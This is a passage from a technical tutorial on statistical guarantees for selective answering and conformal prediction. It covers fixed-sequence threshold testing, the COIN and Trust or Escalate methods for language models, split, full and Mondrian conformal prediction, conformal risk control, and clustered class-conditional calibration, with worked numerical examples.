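| Fixed sequence over a fine grid, starting at the top 200 | 0.05 | about 645 |

The result of fixed-sequence testing depends on the starting threshold. A very strict threshold may accept too few examples to pass even if every answer is correct, and the procedure then stops without certifying anything. For instance, only nine examples are above Balaji's strictest threshold, and at δ = 0.10 nine correct answers are too few to certify any target below 23%. In an ImageNet experiment with a target of 15%, *Learn then Test* excludes thresholds that accept fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. Certifying that target at δ = 0.10 requires at least 15 accepted images with no errors, so the remaining thresholds accept enough images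 to be able to pass.

The proof does not apply if testing starts at the first threshold that passes, because the calibration data then determine the starting point. Balaji tried this, and average acceptance rose from 21% to 43%. Balaji's valid alternative fixes the thresholds on training data and starts where enough examples should be available. With a target of three quarters of each model's overall error rate, it raised average acceptance from 5% under a Bonferroni correction to 16%, and it certified some threshold in 28% of calibration draws, up from 10%.

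Another option is to start testing at several thresholds and divide δ among these starting points rather than among all the thresholds. *I-CALM* (2026), a study of abstention in language models, uses this *multi-start* version as an alternative to a Bonferroni correction over its whole grid. The multi-start version is suitable when nobody knows in advance which part of the grid is safe.

### COIN: filtering answers to questions

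*COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025; published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026) applies the Clopper-Pearson bound to question answering. The language model gives one answer per question, and the system returns it if an uncertainty score is low enough. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the options, which is high when several options seem likely. For open questions, the system samples ten responses, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

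Wang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and 2,000 open questions from TriviaQA. They used half of each dataset for calibration, set δ to 0.05 and repeated the experiment on 100 random splits. The average error rate among accepted test answers stayed below the targets. With a target of 15% on CommonsenseQA, their method kept 85% of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's correct answers, while conformal alignment, an earlier method that selects answers from a batch, kept 49%.

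An average error below the target does not confirm the guarantee, however, because far more than 5% of the splits could still exceed the target. The comparison of bounds is also hard to interpret. With Vicuna-13B and a target of 25%, the Hoeffding version kept 92% of correct answers and the Clopper-Pearson version kept 79%, even though the looser Hoeffding bound can never accept more answers on the same data. The scoring probably explains this, since it counts a split as zero if its test error exceeds the target. The Clopper-Pearson version operates closer to the target, so more of its splits count as zero.

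COIN's formula for the threshold requires every stricter threshold to pass as well, which amounts to fixed-sequence testing. But in its practical instructions, COIN takes the largest uncertainty threshold that passes, without requiring the stricter ones to pass. It justifies this by observing that the risk nearly always rises with the threshold, and its proof covers only a threshold fixed in advance. Near-monotone risk is a good reason to test thresholds from strictest to loosest, but stopping at the first failure controls δ.

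The formula also needs a starting threshold. If a threshold accepts only one calibration answer, and that answer is correct, the bound is still 0.95 for δ = 0.05. Applying the rule literally to every threshold would therefore certify nothing at any useful target. A valid implementation would have to fix a starting threshold in advance, one expected to accept enough examples.

### Trust or Escalate: deciding when to rely on an AI judge

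Developers often ask one language model to judge which of two responses is better. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) lets the judge abstain and counts its verdict as wrong if it disagrees with the human preference. The method simulates up to five annotators by showing the judge a few example preferences from each and having it predict a verdict for each set. The confidence score is the average of the resulting probabilities, so it is low when the simulated annotators disagree.

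The system sends each comparison to Mistral-7B, then GPT-3.5-turbo, then GPT-4-turbo, stopping at the first judge that is confident enough and abstaining if none is. Jung and colleagues give each judge a third of δ and calibrate its threshold on the comparisons that the earlier judges left undecided. The overall risk is a weighted average of the three judges' risks, so if each is at most α, the overall risk is too.

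With 500 calibration examples and δ = 0.10, they ran 1,000 random splits and counted how often agreement with humans on the test data met the target. For comparison, they also set GPT-4's threshold at the loosest value that kept the observed calibration error below the target, without allowing for sampling error.

| Data and target | Method | Comparisons judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
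| Summaries, 90% agreement | Trust or Escalate | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries, 90% agreement | GPT-4, observed error only | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Chatbot responses, 85% agreement | Trust or Escalate | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chatbot responses, 85% agreement | GPT-4, observed error only | 60.9% | 54.4% |

Thresholds chosen from the observed error alone met the target only about half the time, as expected without a safety margin. On summaries, the correction lowered acceptance by only two percentage points. On chatbot responses, the cascade judged more comparisons than GPT-4 alone. These success rates test the high-probability guarantee more directly than an average error rate does, although the test data add some sampling error.

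Jung and colleagues explicitly use fixed-sequence testing, starting from a strict confidence threshold such as 0.999 and moving to looser ones. As in COIN, the proof applies the bound to the selected threshold as if it had been fixed in advance. The argument in *Learn then Test* fills this gap for a single judge, provided the order and starting point do not depend on the calibration labels. The starting point matters here as well, because a judge given a third of δ = 0.10 needs at least 33 error-free examples to certify 90% agreement. The proof for the cascade also treats the earlier judges' thresholds as fixed during calibration of the next judge, although all the thresholds come from the same 500 examples.

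### How often an issued certificate is wrong

Under all these guarantees, a calibration set counts as a success if the procedure certifies no threshold, since a system that never answers makes no errors. But a user deploys a threshold only when the procedure certifies one. Balaji points out that if this happens with probability P, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ/P. When P is no larger than δ, the guarantee allows every issued certificate to be wrong.

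Balaji simulated this procedure with known true risks, using the Clopper-Pearson bound with a Bonferroni correction and δ = 0.10. In one setting, the model's overall error rate was 16%, the target was 12%, and there were 154 calibration problems. The procedure certified a threshold in 56% of draws, and 0.3% of those certificates were wrong. In another, the error rate was 22%, the target was 11%, and there were 78 calibration problems. The procedure certified a threshold in only 0.4% of draws, and 69% of those certificates were wrong.

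The failures were mostly small. In seven of the eight settings, the median true risk among wrong certificates was 4% to 12% above the target in relative terms, or a median of at most about 12.3% for a target of 11%. Across all draws, the failure rate never exceeded 0.3%, below the permitted 10%.

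## How conformal prediction guarantees that a set contains the answer

With a small calibration set, a method that certifies a threshold may fail to certify any, and the system then answers no questions. Conformal prediction can instead put more labels in the prediction set. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s.

### The split conformal algorithm

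The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Train a model on one part of the data and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when label y fits input x badly. For a classifier, a common choice is one minus the probability that the model gives to y.
2. Compute the score of the correct label for each of n calibration examples.
3. Sort these scores and take the k-th smallest as the threshold, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
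4. For a new input, output every label whose score does not exceed the threshold. If k is larger than n, output every label.

Suppose a model answers questions with four options, and we have nine calibration questions. The right options' scores, from lowest to highest, are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 0.85. With α = 0.20, k is 10 × 0.80 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.62. On a new question, the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.58, 0.39, 0.02 and 0.01. Their scores are 0.42, 0.61, 0.98 and 0.99, so the prediction set is {A, B}.

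With α = 0.05, k would be 10, but there is no tenth score, so the set must include all four options. A set can exclude an option only if n is at least 1/α − 1, which means 9 calibration examples for α = 0.10, 19 for α = 0.05 and 99 for α = 0.01.

### The proof from ranks

The right option on the new question also has a nonconformity score, although we do not know which option is right. If the ten questions are exchangeable and no scores tie, this tenth score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions in the ranking from lowest to highest. The prediction set misses the right option only if that option's score is above the eighth smallest calibration score, which puts it in ninth or tenth position. The probability of this is 2/10.

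In general, the set contains the true label exactly when the new score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. Therefore

P(set contains the true label) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Rounding k up adds less than 1/(n + 1) to the coverage. Ties can only raise it further.

The proof also shows why the formula uses n + 1 instead of n. With 20 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the formula gives the 19th smallest score. The new score is among the 19 smallest of 21 with a probability of 90.5%, so the coverage is above the 90% target. Using n would give the 18th smallest score, since 18 is 90% of 20, and the coverage would be only 85.7%.

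The calibration and test examples must be exchangeable once the training data are fixed. The training data can come from elsewhere, so the method works with a language model trained on web text and calibrated on medical questions, as long as the test questions resemble the calibration questions. If they don't, weighted versions of the method can sometimes correct for the difference.

### Conformal p-values

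An equivalent procedure computes a conformal p-value for each candidate label:

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (n + 1).

The prediction set consists of the labels whose p-value is above α.

| Option | Model's probability | Nonconformity score | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 2 | 0.3 |
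| C | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.1 |

At α = 0.20 the set is {A, B}, as before. At α = 0.30 it is {A}, and at α = 0.40 it is empty. A label's p-value measures how unusual the example would be if that label were correct, not the probability that the label is correct. The correct label has a p-value of 0.1 or less at most a tenth of the time.

With nine calibration scores, the p-values are multiples of 0.1, so at α = 0.05 every set contains all the options and coverage is 100%. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, describe *smoothed p-values*, which remove this excess by randomisation:

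p(y) = (number of higher calibration scores + τ × (1 + number of equal ones)) / (n + 1),

where τ is a random number between 0 and 1. Option C then has a p-value of τ/10, so at α = 0.05 the set excludes it half the time. Coverage is exactly 1 − α, even with ties. The disadvantage is that two runs on the same question can give different sets.

### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets aside some of the labelled data for calibration. The original method, now known as *full conformal prediction*, does not need to. For each candidate label, it adds the new input with that label to the data, retrains the model on all n + 1 examples, scores them all and computes a p-value. If the training procedure ignores the order of the examples, it treats all n + 1 alike, so their scores are exchangeable when the candidate is the true label.

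A data set from Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, is small enough to work by hand. In 1900, students of the mathematician Emanuel Czuber repeatedly drew balls from an urn of six and counted how often one particular ball came up in each 100 draws. Sorted from lowest to highest, their first nineteen counts were

10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22.

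To predict the twentieth number at α = 0.05, we add a candidate to the list, average all twenty numbers and use each number's distance from the average as its score. A candidate has a p-value of 1/20, and drops out of the set, only if it is further from the average than all nineteen others. With 23 as the candidate, the average is 16.85. The candidate is 6.15 away and the 10 already in the list is 6.85 away, so 23 stays in the set. With 24, the average is 16.9. The candidate is 7.1 away and the 10 is 6.9 away, so 24 drops out. At the lower end, 10 stays and 9 drops out.

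The prediction set is therefore the whole numbers from 10 to 23. Shafer and Vovk get the same range from the same counts with R. A. Fisher's 1935 formula, which assumes a normal distribution. The actual twentieth count was 16.

Here "retraining" only meant recomputing an average. A classifier with four options would need four training runs for every new question, which is impractical for a large neural network. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced the split version in 2002 to avoid this repeated training. It trains the model once, but leaves fewer examples for training, which can make the sets larger.

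### Why a poor model gets large sets

If a model cannot distinguish right labels from wrong ones, its scores for both have the same distribution, so a threshold that admits 90% of right labels also admits about 90% of wrong ones. This explains why Mariya found sets containing nearly every label when testing Jais on Arabic questions.

The same happens with numerical predictions. If the score is the absolute error of a temperature forecast, the prediction set is the forecast plus or minus the threshold. Intervals with 90% coverage are about ±2 degrees for a model whose errors are below 2 degrees 90% of the time, and about ±15 degrees for a model whose errors are below 15 degrees 90% of the time.

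The choice of score also affects how large the sets are and how evenly they cover different inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that scoring a label by one minus its probability gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups of inputs too rarely and easy ones too often. Their alternative, *adaptive prediction sets*, adds up the model's probabilities from the most likely label down to the one in question. For option B above, this score is 0.58 + 0.39 = 0.97. This method tends to spread coverage more evenly, but its sets are usually larger. The marginal guarantee holds for both scores.

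### What the marginal guarantee leaves out

Category-conditional validity guarantees coverage within groups, but 90% coverage for every possible input would be better still. Vovk (2012) proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions when each exact input has zero probability. Any method that did would have to include every label, right or wrong, at least 90% of the time. With four possible labels, the sets would contain at least 3.6 labels on average.

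The marginal guarantee limits how many inputs can have very low coverage. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits from standard probability inequalities. Markov's inequality, the simplest of these, implies that if the average probability of a miss is at most 0.10, a miss probability of 0.50 or higher is still possible, but for no more than 20% of inputs.

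The stated probability may also stop applying once we see the set, because it describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data. Shafer and Vovk give the example of a 95% predictor with two possible labels. A set that contains both labels is certainly right, and an empty set is certainly wrong. Someone who offered 19-to-1 odds on every set would lose money to an opponent who bet only against the empty ones.

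The guarantee applies to one prediction at a time. If a report relies on ten prediction sets with 90% coverage each, the probability that all ten contain the true answer is only about 35% (0.9¹⁰), assuming the examples are independent draws and the calibration set is large.

### Errors over a sequence of predictions

Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer originally studied an online setting, where each label becomes known after its prediction and the example is then added to the data for later predictions. If the examples are exchangeable and the scores have no ties, the errors of full conformal prediction in this setting are independent, even though successive predictions reuse much of the same data.

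Angelopoulos and colleagues explain why the p-values at different steps are independent. The p-value at step 100 depends on which of the first 100 examples came last, while the p-value at step 101 uses those 100 examples only as an unordered collection. Under exchangeability, knowing the collection doesn't help predict which example came last, so the first p-value doesn't help predict the second. The law of large numbers then applies, and the share of errors approaches α over a long sequence.

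*Hedging predictions in machine learning* tracks the errors of a nearest-neighbour conformal predictor on 9,298 handwritten digits in random order. At 95% confidence, the theory predicts about 465 errors, with a standard deviation of 21.

Most deployed systems instead calibrate once and keep the same threshold. If that threshold happens to be too low, every later prediction has a higher chance of error. The long-run share of errors then depends on the calibration set, and can stay above α no matter how many predictions the system makes.

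### How coverage varies between calibration sets

For independent draws and continuous scores, we can calculate exactly how much the coverage varies. Replace each score by its percentile in the true distribution of scores, so that the calibration scores become n independent random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The coverage obtained from one fixed calibration set is then the k-th smallest of these numbers, which follows a known distribution:

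coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

Its mean is k/(n + 1), as in the rank proof, and its variance is k(n + 1 − k) / ((n + 1)²(n + 2)). At α = 0.10, this gives the following results:

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 0.90 | Chance of coverage below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46th smallest score | 0.902 | 0.041 | 43% | 11% |
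| 200 | 181st | 0.900 | 0.021 | 47% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.900 | 0.0095 | 48% | under 0.001% |

With a larger calibration set, coverage falls short of the 90% target by less, but it still falls short almost half the time because the target is for average coverage. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends 1,000 calibration examples for this target, since about 96% of calibration sets of that size give coverage within two percentage points of it.

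*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) points out that measuring coverage on a test set adds further variation. With 1,000 calibration and 100 test examples, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is about 0.031, mostly because the test set is small. A measured coverage of 85% would therefore not be good evidence of a mistake in the code.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

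Vovk's 2012 paper gives a high-probability guarantee on set coverage. Vovk calls this *training-conditional validity*, counting the calibration examples as part of the training data. Split conformal prediction achieves it if we run the algorithm at a stricter level α′, for example

α′ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

With n = 1,000, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, α′ is about 0.061, and the threshold moves from the 901st smallest score to the 940th. This formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is again looser than necessary. Vovk also gives an exact binomial version: the j-th smallest score is a safe threshold if

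P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ n − j) ≤ δ.

With 1,000 calibration examples, this calculation sets the threshold at the 916th score, which gives 91.5% coverage on average. With 50 examples, it sets the threshold at the 49th score, which gives 96% on average, while the Hoeffding formula produces no usable threshold. The calculation resembles the Clopper-Pearson check on accepted answers and has the same minimum sample size. With α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, a set can exclude a label only if there are at least 29 calibration examples, compared with nine for the marginal guarantee.

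This guarantee does not extend to full conformal prediction in general, even for independent draws. In 2022, *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* reported that no comparable finite-sample result was known for distribution-free methods other than split conformal. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a theorem showing that no such result is possible for full conformal prediction without further assumptions. For any distribution in which no single input value has positive probability, they construct a score that gives zero coverage on roughly a fraction α of large data sets. The marginal guarantee still holds because coverage on the other data sets is high enough to compensate. Their score is highly artificial, and full conformal prediction may well behave better with scores people use in practice.

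### Conformal risk control

A prediction set either contains the true label or misses it, but many tasks have degrees of error. When a model marks the tumour pixels in a scan, missing 2% of them is less serious than missing all of them. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends split conformal prediction to losses that measure the degree of error.

Their method adjusts a setting λ, where higher values mean more caution. In the tumour example, the system marks every pixel whose estimated probability is at least 1 − λ, so raising λ marks more pixels. The loss Lᵢ(λ) is the share of tumour pixels missed in image i. The theorem requires three things of the loss, apart from a technical continuity condition:

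- It never rises as λ increases.
- It never exceeds some known maximum B, which is 1 here.
- At the most cautious setting, it is at most α on every example.

Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on the n calibration examples. The method chooses the smallest λ, written λ̂, for which

(n/(n + 1)) R̂(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and uses the most cautious setting if no λ qualifies. For exchangeable examples, the expected loss on a new one is then at most α.

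The second term allows for the largest possible loss on the new example. With B = 1 and α = 0.10, the average calibration loss can be at most 0.0991 for 1,000 examples and 0.082 for 50. If the loss is 1 when a prediction set misses the true label and 0 otherwise, the rule allows at most 99 misses among 1,000 examples. The threshold is then the 901st smallest score, the same as in split conformal prediction.

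The proof compares λ̂ with a setting we cannot compute. Let λ* be the smallest λ for which the average loss over all n + 1 examples, including the new one, is at most α.

1. Exchangeability means that the new example is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ* is therefore the expected average loss over all of them, which is at most α.
2. The new example's loss is at most B. Any λ that satisfies the calibration rule therefore also keeps the average over all n + 1 examples at or below α, so λ̂ is at least as large as λ*.
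3. Since the loss never rises with λ, the new example's loss at λ̂ is at most its loss at λ*. Its expected loss at λ̂ is therefore at most α.

Only the third step uses monotonicity. Without monotonicity, a more cautious setting could have a higher loss, and the expected loss could be close to B whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) replaces this step with a condition on how much the expected loss changes when one example is added or removed.

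Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the original method on images of gut polyps, with a target of 0.10 for the average share of polyp pixels missed. They calibrated on 1,000 images and tested on 781, over 1,000 random splits. The average share missed was 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114 between splits. If the results were spread roughly symmetrically, over 40% of the splits exceeded 0.10. The guarantee permits this because it covers the expected share, not the share in each split. Missing a tenth of every polyp and missing one polyp in ten completely would also both meet the target.

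## Mondrian conformal prediction: validity in each category

A conformal predictor can meet its target error rate on average while far exceeding it on one kind of input. In their 2005 book on conformal prediction, Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer tested a nearest-neighbour predictor on 9,298 handwritten digits, with α = 0.05. *libconform v0.1.0* (Fassbender, 2019) reports that the error rate was close to 5% overall, but 11.7% on images of "5" and below 1% on images of "0".

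The differences can be much larger when there are more classes. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023) calibrated an image classifier on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with a target coverage of 90%. The prediction sets contained the right label for 89.8% of pictures overall, but for 99.2% of flamingos and 50.8% of water jugs.

Mondrian conformal prediction prevents this by calibrating separately in each category. Vovk, David Lindsay, Ilia Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced it in 2003 in "Mondrian Confidence Machine". Vovk's list of the group's early papers, *Conformal prediction (old series of working papers)*, describes it as a simple modification of the original method with better conditional properties. It is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known pictures divide the canvas into rectangles that do not overlap,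 just as the method divides the space of possible examples into categories.

### Taxonomies and category p-values

A taxonomy is a rule κ that assigns every example (x, y) to exactly one category. The category may depend on the input (e.g. medical or general questions), the label (e.g. the ten digits), or both.

Vovk lets the rule that assigns categories depend on the training examples, so one can train a model first and then define categories by which examples are difficult for the model. Zeni and colleagues describe a more general version for full conformal prediction, in which an example's category may depend on all the other examples but not on their order.

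For each candidate label y, the method computes a p-value from calibration examples in the same category as (x, y):

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration examples in that category with scores at least as high as s(x, y)) / (1 + number of calibration examples in that category).

As before, the prediction set consists of the labels with p-values above α. This is equivalent to giving each category its own threshold. For a category with n_c calibration examples, the threshold is the k_c-th smallest of their scores, where k_c = ⌈(n_c + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

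For example, suppose the nine calibration questions in the previous section were all general questions, and we have nine medical ones as well. The medical questions are harder for the model, so the right options have higher nonconformity scores. The target is α = 0.20.

| Calibration questions | Scores of the right options | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 9 general | 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62, 0.85 | 8th smallest, 0.62 |
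| 9 medical | 0.10, 0.22, 0.35, 0.48, 0.57, 0.66, 0.78, 0.91, 0.97 | 8th smallest, 0.91 |
| All 18 together | Both lists combined | 16th smallest, 0.85 |

With the common threshold of 0.85, the prediction set contains the right option for all nine general questions but only seven of the nine medical ones. Suppose the model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.70, 0.14, 0.10 and 0.06 on a new medical question, so that their scores are 0.30, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.94. The prediction set is {A} with the common threshold and {A, B, C} with the medical threshold. On a general question with the same probabilities, the set would still be {A}. Separate calibration therefore makes the sets larger where the model is less reliable and can make them smaller elsewhere.

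### Why the guarantee holds within a category

The proof applies the rank argument from split conformal prediction inside one category. The n calibration examples and the new example must all be exchangeable, and the taxonomy must be fixed without using these examples.

1. Suppose we learn the category of every example but nothing else about it. The new example is in category c, along with n_c of the calibration examples.
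2. Swapping any two examples in category c leaves the list of categories unchanged. Knowing the list therefore makes no order of these n_c + 1 examples more likely than any other, and their scores are still exchangeable.
3. If no scores tie, the new example's score is equally likely to take any of the n_c + 1 ranks. The set misses the true label only if this rank is above k_c.

Therefore

P(set contains the true label | new example is in category c) ≥ 1 − α,

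since k_c/(n_c + 1) is at least 1 − α whatever the value of n_c. Ties can only raise the coverage. With smoothed p-values, the coverage in each category is exactly 1 − α.

Category-conditional validity is strictly stronger than the ordinary marginal guarantee, which follows from it by averaging over the categories. It is still marginal in that it averages over calibration sets.

The proof compares examples only within a category, so it requires exchangeability only within each category. The guarantee therefore still holds if some categories become more common after calibration. For the same reason, each category can have its own α. Zeni and colleagues give the example of credit applications, where classifying a high-risk applicant as low risk may cost more than the opposite mistake. A lender could allow a 1% error rate for high-risk applicants and 10% for the others.

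### Categories of inputs and categories of labels

If the categories depend only on the input, we know the new example's category before making a prediction and can apply one threshold to all its candidate labels. We can define the categories using anything computed from the input, including the model's output.

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2023), in *Conditional validity of heteroskedastic conformal regression*, divide inputs by how noisy the outcome seems to be. In their example, two groups follow the same trend, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other. Standard conformal prediction gives every input an interval of the same width. At a target of 80%, these intervals contained all the outcomes in the less noisy group but only 60% of those in the noisier one. To correct this, one can estimate the standard deviation at each input, sort the inputs into equally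 large bins by this estimate, and calibrate separately in each bin. One can also keep a single threshold and divide each error by the estimated standard deviation. This too gives noisier inputs wider intervals, but coverage is equal across noise levels only under further assumptions about the data.

Categories based on labels require a different procedure, since the new example's label is unknown. The method tests each candidate label in that label's own category. To decide whether "5" belongs in the set for a new image, it compares the image's score for "5" with the scores of calibration images that really show a 5. For "0", it uses the calibration images of 0. The guarantee becomes

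P(set contains y | true label is y) ≥ 1 − α for every label y.

This is *label-conditional validity*. Vovk tested it on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages labelled as email or spam. Each of eight random splits used 2,602 messages for training, 999 for calibration and 1,000 for testing, with α = 0.05. The table shows averages over the splits.

| | One threshold | One threshold per label |
|---|---|---|
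| Errors, all messages | 5.75% | 5.11% |
| Errors on email | 3.64% | 5.10% |
| Errors on spam | 9.06% | 5.15% |
| Sets containing both labels | 0.41% | 1.15% |
| Empty sets | 0.95% | 0.33% |

On average, separate thresholds almost eliminated the difference in error rate between email and spam, and only slightly more sets contained both labels. The error rate on spam still ranged from 2.9% to 7.9% between splits, because each split had only about 400 spam messages for calibration and about as many for testing.

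With a single threshold, error rates also varied across inputs, averaging 6.70% on messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% on the rest. Calibrating by label does not guarantee equal error rates for these groups, which would need their own categories.

A spam filter can use the label-conditional guarantee. Losing a genuine email is usually worse than letting some spam through, so Vovk suggests classifying a message as spam only if its p-value for "email" is at most some small α. The probability that the filter discards a genuine email is then at most α. With 600 genuine emails for calibration and α = 0.01, the filter discards a message only if it looks more like spam than the sixth most spam-like of those emails.

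The guarantee limits the error rate among genuine emails, but it does not limit the share of messages marked as spam that are genuine. Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are spam and the error rate on email is 5%. Up to 495 genuine emails could then get the set {spam}, along with at most 100 spam messages, so more than four in five of the messages marked as spam could be genuine. Limiting that share requires conditioning on the system's decision, which label-based categories do not do.

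### How many examples a category needs

The minimum sample size now applies to each category separately. With α = 0.05, a category needs at least 19 calibration examples before the method can use them to exclude a label. If the categories are labels, a label with fewer than 19 examples appears in every prediction set, however implausible it is for the input. If the categories are groups of inputs, every prediction set in a group with fewer than 19 examples contains all the labels.

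Collecting 19 examples of a category that makes up 1% of the data requires labelling about 1,900 examples on average. A category that makes up 0.1% requires about 19,000, unless we can search for rare examples directly.

Coverage in a small category depends heavily on which examples we draw, even when there are enough of them to exclude labels. If the draws are independent and the scores are continuous, this coverage follows the same Beta distribution as before, with n_c in place of n.

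| Calibration examples in the category | Target | Mean coverage | Chance that coverage is at least 5 points too low | Chance that it is at least 10 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.909 | 20% | 11% |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.950 | 14% | 5% |

In both rows, the threshold is the highest calibration score. With ten examples, coverage is therefore below 80% only if all ten scores fall in the lowest 80% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. Ding and colleagues use this example to explain how calibrating each class separately can guarantee coverage for every class, yet leave about 107 of 1,000 classes with ten examples each below 80% coverage after any one calibration. The guarantee holds for each class on average over calibration sets, but a deployed system uses only one.

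Vovk advises against letting a typical category fall below about 100 examples. At that size, the standard deviation of coverage is about two percentage points for a target of 95%.

A high-probability guarantee for every category at once needs still more data. We can get one by dividing δ among the categories, as with a union bound over thresholds. For ten categories of inputs, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.05, each category then needs at least 51 calibration examples before its sets can exclude anything, compared with nine for the guarantee on average.

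### Merging categories and clustering classes

Small categories give specific guarantees but unstable thresholds. Zeni and colleagues connect this trade-off to the reference class problem, an old difficulty in statistics. A group should be large enough to estimate a probability, but its members should be similar enough for that probability to be informative about them. They describe how a predictor that keeps receiving labelled examples can start with one threshold, calibrate by label once it has enough data, and later divide the inputs as well.

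If we can't collect more data, we can merge categories. For example, a hospital with too few cases of each rare cancer could calibrate on all rare cancers together. The guarantee holds only for the merged category as a whole, so errors may be concentrated in one of the cancers. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compares grouping classes by a known hierarchy with grouping them by the distribution of their nonconformity scores. Grouping by scores suits conformal prediction better, but a hierarchy gives more insight into the underlying process.

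Ding and colleagues use the distributions of scores because a common threshold gives equal coverage to any two classes with the same distribution, even if the classes have nothing else in common. Their method, *clustered conformal prediction*, works as follows:

1. Split the calibration data at random into two parts.
2. In one part, summarise each class by several quantiles of its scores, such as the median and the 90th percentile.
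3. Group classes with similar summaries, using k-means clustering. Classes with too few examples to summarise go into a separate "null" group.
4. In the other part, compute one conformal threshold for each cluster. For classes in the null group, use a threshold calibrated on all of that part.

The method guarantees coverage of 1 − α in each cluster. It also gives a weaker guarantee for each class outside the null group. Suppose that, for any two classes in a cluster, the shares of scores below any threshold differ by at most ε. The coverage of a cluster is a weighted average of the coverage of its classes, so no class can be more than ε below that average. Each class therefore has coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. This bound is useful only if ε is small, and ε is unknown.

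The table shows Ding and colleagues' results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, with a target coverage of 90%. They scored each label by one minus its probability. The gap is the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

| Calibration examples per class, on average | One threshold: gap, labels per set | One per class: gap, labels per set | One per cluster: gap, labels per set |
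|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2, 1.9 | 7.7, 354.4 | 4.9, 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2, 1.9 | 5.4, 23.0 | 3.9, 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3, 1.9 | 3.4, 5.1 | 3.1, 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2, 1.9 | 2.8, 4.2 | 2.8, 2.7 |

The sets average 354 labels mostly because of the minimum sample size. At a target of 90%, a class with fewer than nine calibration examples appears in every set. If the classes average ten examples each and the numbers vary by chance, about a third of the classes have fewer than nine. These classes also increase the gap, since their coverage is 100%, above the 90% target.

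Clustering avoided the very large sets and lowered the gap at every sample size in the table. With 75 examples per class, separate calibration matched clustering's gap but still produced larger sets. On iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs in which some classes are much rarer than others, separate calibration remained impractical even with an average of 75 examples per class. Its sets contained 55.3 labels on average, against 3.8 for clustering, and its gap was 4.8 points, against 5.3 for clustering.

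Based on these experiments, Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, and clustering when they have roughly 20 to 75. Separate calibration is a good choice when the classes are balanced and have more than about 75 examples each, or when the rarest class has at least 100. They note that these boundaries vary with the data and the score.

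### Why no useful method covers every single input

Smaller categories give more specific guarantees, and the smallest would each contain a single possible input. A patient wants a prediction that is reliable for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. Vovk's result in the previous section shows that no useful method can guarantee this for all distributions when each exact input has zero probability. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman published a closely related result in 2014.

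The proof shows that a method with this guarantee could not safely exclude any label. Suppose it guarantees 90% coverage at every input, and that in some region it excludes option B 15% of the time because B is wrong there.

1. Since no single input has positive probability, we can shrink the region until it contains, say, one input in a million. With 1,000 calibration examples, the chance that any of them falls in the region is then below 0.1%.
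2. Now imagine a second world that is identical except that B is always the right answer in this region. The calibration data in the two worlds are the same at least 99.9% of the time.
3. In the second world, the method therefore still excludes B at least 14.9% of the time in the region. But B is now the right answer, so coverage there is at most 85.1%, which breaks the promise.

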